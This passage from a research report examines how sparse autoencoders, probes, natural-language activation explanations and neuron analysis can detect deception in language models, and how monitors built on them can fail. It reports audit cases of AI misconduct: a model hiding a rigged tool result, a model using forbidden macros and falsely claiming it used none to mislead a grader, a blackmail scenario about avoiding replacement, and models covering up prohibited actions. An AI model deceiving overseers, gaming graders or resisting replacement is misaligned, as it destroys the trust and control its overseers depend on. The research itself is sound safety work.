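Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using the one that works best for the task. On this view a dictionary is a tool, and no single one is right for every task, just as no single magnification on a microscope is. When they used the best single latent to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy was complicated and differed from one dataset to another, so the choice has to depend on the task.

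This works well for a task with labelled examples, such as detecting the language of a text. The auditors have no labelled examples of the assistant's hidden motives, so they can't tell which size works best. They could choose a size by testing models that researchers have given a known hidden aim, but they would have to assume that the best choice carries over to a different model and its dictionaries. They would also need to fix the size before looking at the transcript, since otherwise they could pick whichever size supports the verdict they prefer.

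The pragmatic approach gives up the claim that the latents are the model's own units. The first auditor could say only that a detector with a particular record on a given set of examples has fired. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but it's a much weaker claim than saying the model meant to deceive the client.

### Trusting only what recurs

Another response is to train many dictionaries and rely only on stable latents, meaning those that appear in most of the dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues provide good evidence for this approach. When they removed stable latents from GPT-2's reconstructions, the reconstruction and the model's predictions became much worse. Removing four times as many unstable latents, to allow for how rarely those fire, did little damage. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their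 labels, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable latents.

Checking whether latents recur across runs can also reveal a problem that labels miss. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatic labels could still score highly, but the share of stable latents collapsed. They also built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of many runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

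*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering a model's true features, but agreement doesn't make dictionaries correct, because they can share a mistake. Absorption may be such a mistake, because it comes from the training loss, which is the same for every seed. In the comparison above, ReLU dictionaries were by far the most stable, and in *SAEBench* the same type had the most absorption. If the second auditor trained 20 more dictionaries of a million latents, the "deception" latent might fail to fire on the bookkeeper's claim in all of them.

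Agreement can also come from how researchers set up the runs. Shi and colleagues describe a study of "archetypal" dictionaries, a design known for its stability, in which the runs matched because they all started from the same point. With independent starting points, the design had no advantage. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement within that collection is weak evidence that a latent would reappear with a different seed. Newer methods are designed to make independent runs agree. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse combination for each activation, and reports more consistent dictionaries for several language and vision models. That would reduce disagreement due to seeds, but the auditors' dictionaries differ in size.

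Requiring latents to recur across dictionary sizes as well would exclude too much. A general concept that splits has no single close match in the larger dictionary, so the rule could discard "deception" and keep "percent sign". It would also discard rare latents. Unstable latents have little effect on the model's predictions on average, but they could still matter for something the model does once in a million conversations, which an overseer may care about.

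### Judging by causal effect

The auditors could instead ignore the lists and test what changes when they intervene. If turning down a feature makes the assistant admit that it never checked the invoices, the feature's label hardly matters. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, slightly supports this approach. SAEs trained with different seeds found quite different directions, with an average similarity of about 0.35 after matching, while the study's measure of how causal effects are localized stayed stable. But that stability was across networks trained with different seeds, so it doesn't show that different dictionaries for one network would lead to the same causal conclusions.

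In the auditors' case, the first auditor sets the "deception" latent to zero, which removes 3p from the activation. The second auditor can only set "finished work" to zero, which removes 3p + 4c, so the model may lose information about the invoices as well as the deception. Both auditors measure causal effects, but of different changes to the activation, because their dictionaries divide it into latents differently.

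Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for how similar two latents' effects are. If the model's output responds to small changes in the activation in the same way on every input, then

causal similarity = (similarity of firing) × (similarity of the directions' effects on the output)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so two latents that rarely fire together can't have similar effects overall, even if they have the same direction. A one-to-one comparison will therefore make a general latent and a narrow piece of it look causally different.

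The result of an intervention also depends on the question. In the Kobe Bryant example, latents for California and Los Angeles were among the most influential when Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the state capital. For a question about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, Templeton and colleagues found that those two latents had little effect and that the latents for Bryant and the Lakers were the most influential. Even for a single question, comparing the right answer with a different wrong answer could identify latents for trivia in general as influential.

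Judging by effect therefore leaves an overseer without a list to check in advance. It also requires a behaviour to measure, so it would miss a motive that isn't currently affecting the output. The auditors could avoid the packaging problem by removing p directly, with the same result for both, but they would then be relying on a direction that didn't have to come from either dictionary.

### Different lists, one geometry

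Dictionaries of different sizes may show different things without contradicting each other. Bart and colleagues compare them to levels of description in science, where cells and organisms, or atoms and molecules, are each useful in different contexts.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though individual latents don't match. The main directions of that region in one run described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as their own. The runs seem to divide a shared region differently, although the researchers don't claim this explains every unstable latent.

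If so, translating between dictionaries should be possible, and Suvorikova and colleagues propose a method. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared firing strength. They then redistribute the weights of one dictionary over the latents of another so as to minimize a total penalty, which is larger when weight moves between latents that fire differently. Suppose a "deception" latent splits into four latents with the same direction, which fire on separate cases and carry 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its weight. The translation sends those shares to the four latents.

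Matching latents one to one would miss this. The similarity of firing between the original latent and each piece is the square root of the piece's share, so the four values are 0.63, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.32. A researcher using a cutoff of 0.7 would reject all four and conclude that the concept had disappeared. Similarly, if a more specific latent has absorbed 20% of the general latent's weight, then 80% goes to the general latent's counterpart and 20% to the specific one. These results hold for small groups of latents considered alone. In a full dictionary, every latent competes for the same weight, and the translation may be less clear.

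The comparison with maps also has limits. A large-scale map shows the same ground as a small-scale one in more detail, but stitching shows that a small dictionary can omit some concepts entirely. Different SAEs can also recover the same region without recovering the same features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Their SAEs found the plane reliably, but an individual latent for one of those features had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. If the directions for deceiving someone and for writing fiction shared such a plane, every dictionary could recover the plane without any of them separating the two. This response therefore supports the claim that dictionaries describe something real, but it doesn't extend that claim to individual latents, which are what an auditor reads.

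### Whose concepts a dictionary should match

Shi and colleagues point out that whether a dictionary is wrong to merge two concepts depends on what it is supposed to recover. This report has so far treated a dictionary that merges deception with confidentiality as mistaken, but a model may itself merge concepts that often occur together. A dictionary with one merged latent would then describe the model correctly, even though it would not match a list of the concepts that generated the data. The first auditor's latent might be accurate in this sense, because the assistant might not distinguish keeping a client's secrets from deceiving the client.

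Shi and colleagues make this point only about merging. The same defense would work for absorption only if the model stopped representing the general concept whenever the specific one was present, since the absorbed latent is inactive in those cases. But in the spelling experiments, the model still used the first letter of "short" when the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

Accepting the model's own categories creates a problem for the auditors, who want to know whether the assistant deceived the client in the ordinary sense of the word. If the model's nearest category also covers discretion, even a perfectly accurate dictionary would show only that broader category, and the auditors would still have to find out whether anyone had reconciled the invoices.

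## Dictionaries with several levels of detail, and methods that use no dictionary

Splitting and absorption follow from the way researchers train SAEs, so a different design might avoid them. Several designs try to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. Other methods use no dictionary and interpret the model using probes, written explanations or its own neurons. With any of these methods, an overseer needs to know whether the answer to "is the model lying?" still depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the dictionary's size.

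### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary that contains several smaller ones, like a set of Russian nesting dolls. Their main version, for Gemma 2 2B, has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full list. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without any of the later latents. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is the sum of the errors:

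loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The parent and child example from the absorption proof shows why this helps. Suppose the smaller dictionary has only the parent latent and the larger one has both. The larger dictionary's reconstruction is still exact for every δ, but the parent latent alone reconstructs f₁ + f₂ as (1 − δ)f₁, a squared error of 1 + δ². If the child is present on 2% of tokens and λ is 0.1, full absorption (δ = 1) raises the average error by 0.02 but lowers the sparsity penalty by only 0.002. The sum of the error and the penalty is lowest at δ = 0.05, so the parent latent keeps 95% of its full strength when the child is present. The SAEs for Gemma limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength, but including the smaller dictionaries' reconstruction errors in the loss discourages absorption in the same way.

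The table compares the Matryoshka dictionary with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, each with an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. The score comes from *SAEBench* and probably overcounts absorption, but it does so for both dictionaries. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on almost every measure, while other types often got worse.

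For example, in a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and also one that fired on all female names, including those two.

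The researcher still has to choose dictionary sizes, now several instead of one. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested dictionaries instead of five, the model's predictions from the reconstructions improved but absorption increased. With ten, absorption decreased slightly, but predictions and automatic labels got much worse.

The nested loss also protects a general latent only if that latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the latents that might absorb it. Female names are common in children's stories, so a latent for them easily falls in an early group. Lying may be too rare in web text to have a latent among the first 2,048, or even the first 30,720. If the "lying" and "false excuse" latents are both in the last group, no part of the loss requires one to work without the other, and training still favors absorption. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test this, but *SAEBench* has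 released Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, so researchers could check which group the deception latents belong to.

### Feature hedging

Latents in a small dictionary are prone to the opposite error, called hedging. When the dictionary has too few latents to separate two concepts that often occur together, the latent for one also includes part of the other.

In the same example, suppose the dictionary has only one latent, which fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. Its decoder direction is f₁ + hf₂, where h is the amount of the child concept mixed in. The parent occurs alone on 8% of tokens and with the child on 2%, so the average squared error is

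0.08h² + 0.02(1 − h)²

A pure parent latent (h = 0) has an error of 0.020. The error is lowest, at 0.016, when h = 0.2. The best latent includes a fifth of the child's direction because the child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases.

A Matryoshka SAE reduces this mixing but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the larger dictionary has a second latent for the child. When the parent occurs alone, both reconstructions are wrong by hf₂, because the child latent can't fire negatively to cancel the excess. When both concepts occur, the child latent supplies what is missing from the larger dictionary's reconstruction. The sum of the errors is 0.16h² + 0.02(1 − h)², which is lowest at h ≈ 0.11. The early latents of a Matryoshka SAE therefore resist absorption well but are still prone to hedging.

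Absorption makes a monitor that uses a "deception" latent miss cases of deception. If hedging mixes confidentiality into the latent, the monitor may raise false alarms when the model is merely being discreet, and steering with the latent also makes the model more secretive. Matryoshka SAEs did best on two tests of how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts, which suggests that their hedging isn't severe, but one of those tests, the spurious correlation test, failed Chanin's audit.

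### Trees, distilled cores and tied weights

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which general latent a specific one belongs to. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each specific latent a parent and allow it to fire only when the parent does. Dorrell's rule implies that ordinary training would undo this arrangement, so they build it into the encoder:

fᵢ*(x) = fᵢ(x) if the parent of latent i fires, and 0 otherwise

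This gate alone doesn't guarantee that a parent latent and its child are related in meaning. In one of Cao and colleagues' dictionaries, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" qualified as its child. They therefore also require each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation, which pushes the parent's decoder direction towards the child's concept.

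On GPT-2 small, at about 24,600 latents, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better. Their main drawback is dead latents, because a child latent gets little training if its parent rarely fires. Cao and colleagues periodically move dead latents to parents that fire more often. This brought the number of dead latents close to zero in one run, but they still list dead latents as a limitation.

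A tree also gives each latent only one parent, but a false excuse for arriving late is both a lie and part of an apology. If training places the "false excuse" latent under "apologies", the gate keeps the "apologies" latent active but not the "lying" latent. The level-by-level loss might still help keep "lying" active, as it does in a Matryoshka SAE.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address the disagreement between training runs. Their procedure repeats four steps:

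1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. Score each latent in its smallest dictionary by its estimated effect on the model's next-token loss.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Freeze the encoder directions of that set, reset everything else to random values and train again.

After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. New dictionaries built around this core had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, though automatic labels became much less accurate at the sparsest settings. When 197 random directions replaced the core as a control, they almost fell out of use during training, so the procedure does find directions that are useful for reconstruction. Finding the core takes many training runs, but training a new dictionary on it takes no more compute than training an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. A core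 latent can still behave differently in each new dictionary, because training resets its threshold and decoder direction.

The scoring rule makes this core a poor place to look for safety concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling calculate a latent's effect at many token positions and suggest using the 99th percentile as its score. As the formula is written, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, so a "lying" latent that fired on one token in a thousand could never enter the core, however large its effect.

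The simplest fix for absorption is to tie the weights, so that a latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same vector. Absorption requires the two to differ, as in the δ proof, where only the parent latent's encoder changes. With tied weights, a parent latent that points along f₁ must also respond to f₁ at full strength.

Tied weights removed absorption in the toy model with four perpendicular features and in a harder one with ten features in nine dimensions, but reconstruction in the harder model was no longer perfect. When directions overlap, a tied encoder can't tilt away from neighbouring concepts to avoid reading them by mistake, as a separate encoder can. This error would probably be larger in a language model, where many more features share the space, but these experiments didn't include one.

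The published tests of these four designs don't include a safety concept. They measure absorption with first letters or artificial features, and the other tests of Matryoshka SAEs involve professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. The results show that absorption isn't inevitable in SAEs, but they leave open whether any of these dictionaries has a latent that covers all lies.

### Probes and the choice of examples

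A linear probe has no dictionary size, and it has no other latents that could absorb some of the cases it should detect. Martin-Linares and Ling, summarizing *SAEBench*, note that simple probes often match or beat SAE latents when labelled data is available. The clearest advantage of an SAE is that it can reveal structure nobody has labelled.

The labelled examples can reintroduce fragmentation. Suppose the activation for a lie of kind i is 0.3p + cᵢ, where p is a weak general direction for lying and cᵢ is a strong direction for the lie's subject. All these directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The probe is the difference between the average activation for lies and the average for honest statements, and it flags any activation that scores at least halfway between the two averages.

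| Lies in training | Honest examples in training | Probe direction | Score on a training lie | Score on a new kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | Unrelated subjects, averaging zero | 0.3p + c₁ | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Three kinds | Unrelated subjects, averaging zero | 0.3p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| One kind | The same subject | 0.3p | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The probe trained on one kind of lie misses every other kind. Adding two more kinds to the training data helps it detect those two but not a fourth. Adding honest examples about the same subject solves the problem, because the subject cancels out and only p remains. *The Geometry of Lies* uses identically worded denials for this reason.

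The solution works here because every lie contains p and the honest examples match exactly. In a real model, the lies might not share a direction, and if the match were imperfect, the probe would pick up some of the subject matter. Two auditors with different labelled examples could then reach different verdicts, as they could with different dictionaries. Their disagreement would be easier to investigate, since they could exchange examples and see which ones each probe gets wrong. However, auditors can only use a probe to detect a concept that someone has thought to label.

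### Explanations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written explanation instead of a list of active latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system with two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training lowers the average of

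‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor is cut off at the layer h comes from. Because the verbalizer produces nonsense without preparation, the researchers first train the pair on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that improve the reconstruction. The share of variance explained rises from 30–40% after training on summaries to 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

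Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

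This reading uses timing to distinguish a false report from an intention to deceive, which a single "deception" latent firing on the answer couldn't do. The researchers then checked the reading with a method that traces the influence of SAE latents. They found that a latent for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The first came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, and the second came from the tool. The dictionary was useful for testing this specific hypothesis, although the hypothesis hadn't come from the dictionary.

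In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and wrote a line of code declaring that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote.

Editing an explanation can also test whether it reflects something the model uses. In a toy experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

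An NLA has no fixed list of units, so it has no latents to split, but someone still has to decide which wordings count as the same concept, and the measured rate depends on that decision. To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the researchers had a grader read explanations from 50 tokens in each transcript. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as suspicion, because GPQA is a benchmark, while "Indian chemistry exam format" didn't. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, so people can apply the rule consistently.

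Something like absorption could also occur. A reconstructor can infer lying from the phrase "false excuse", so adding the word "lying" does little to improve the reconstruction. The omission is harmless if the person reading makes the same inference, but it would be dangerous if the reconstructor had learned to associate an innocent phrase, such as "reports finished work", with deception. The verbalizer's sentence would then mislead the bookkeeping assistant's second auditor, just as a label could.

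The evidence suggests that such hidden associations aren't widespread. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which wouldn't happen if much of the information depended on exact wording. But this test could miss a rare association, because it measures average reconstruction. The reconstructions also leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and an explanation could omit a concept in that part.

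NLAs invent details, a problem that a list of latents doesn't have. For example, an explanation may correctly identify the subject as Korean royal records but name a source that the text never mentions. False claims were common, and their rate didn't fall with training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the input text, because they can't directly check claims about what the model believes.

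The researchers tested whether the explanations changed in the expected direction. Mentions of being tested were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, where they appeared in only 2 of 50 coding transcripts. They also became rarer when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In a test where the model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is good evidence that NLAs can detect one kind of unspoken belief. A similar validation for lying would need situations that reliably make a model more or less likely to lie knowingly.

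### The model's own neurons

A language model already has a fixed set of units, the neurons in each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. These contributions sum to the MLP's output, apart from any constant term. An auditor who analyzes neurons doesn't have to train a second network or choose a dictionary size, and there is no reconstruction error.

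Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both Korean text and academic citations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field has misread this evidence and that the confusion came from ordinary design problems instead of superposition. The essay's example is InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

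Results from language models offer some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace how a model produces its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

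One of their examples shows why a neuron's output matters. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in the output for both. An automatic description based only on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

Neurons meet one requirement for canonical units, uniqueness, much better than latents do, because two auditors of the same model will always have the same list of neurons. The list is complete for the MLPs' outputs, but it leaves out what the attention layers add to the residual stream. It is less clear whether neurons are atomic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, finds that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they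 do. But it also divides a neuron's behaviour into "modes", and some neurons have several. One neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a reader of its strongest examples could easily miss.

A concept can also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact. An auditor looking for deception would still have to decide which neurons belong together. The number of pieces would depend on the size of the network, which its designers choose, rather than the size of a dictionary. Auditors of the same model would therefore have one less reason to disagree.

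Unlike the redesigned SAEs, neurons have been tested on some safety tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a similarity search selected neurons using the examples that activate them most strongly, their descriptions and what they add to the output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

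Separately trained SAEs would make that comparison harder. But the detection results depend on how the agent or the search chose neurons from their descriptions, so a misleading description could cause the same trouble as a misleading latent label. Detecting harmful text is also easier than detecting a lie, because the harm is often visible in the words.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to list everything a model represents. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had mainly aimed to understand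 a network fully by breaking it into interpretable components, but a complete account had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey cites the need for better monitoring as much as the difficulty of the old programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less of what it is doing. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to asking about its motive.

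Translating activations into text has proved more practical than fully explaining the model's mechanisms, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on this approach in production. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An overseer can reasonably investigate when the text mentions deception, but can't treat text that doesn't mention it as evidence that the model is honest.
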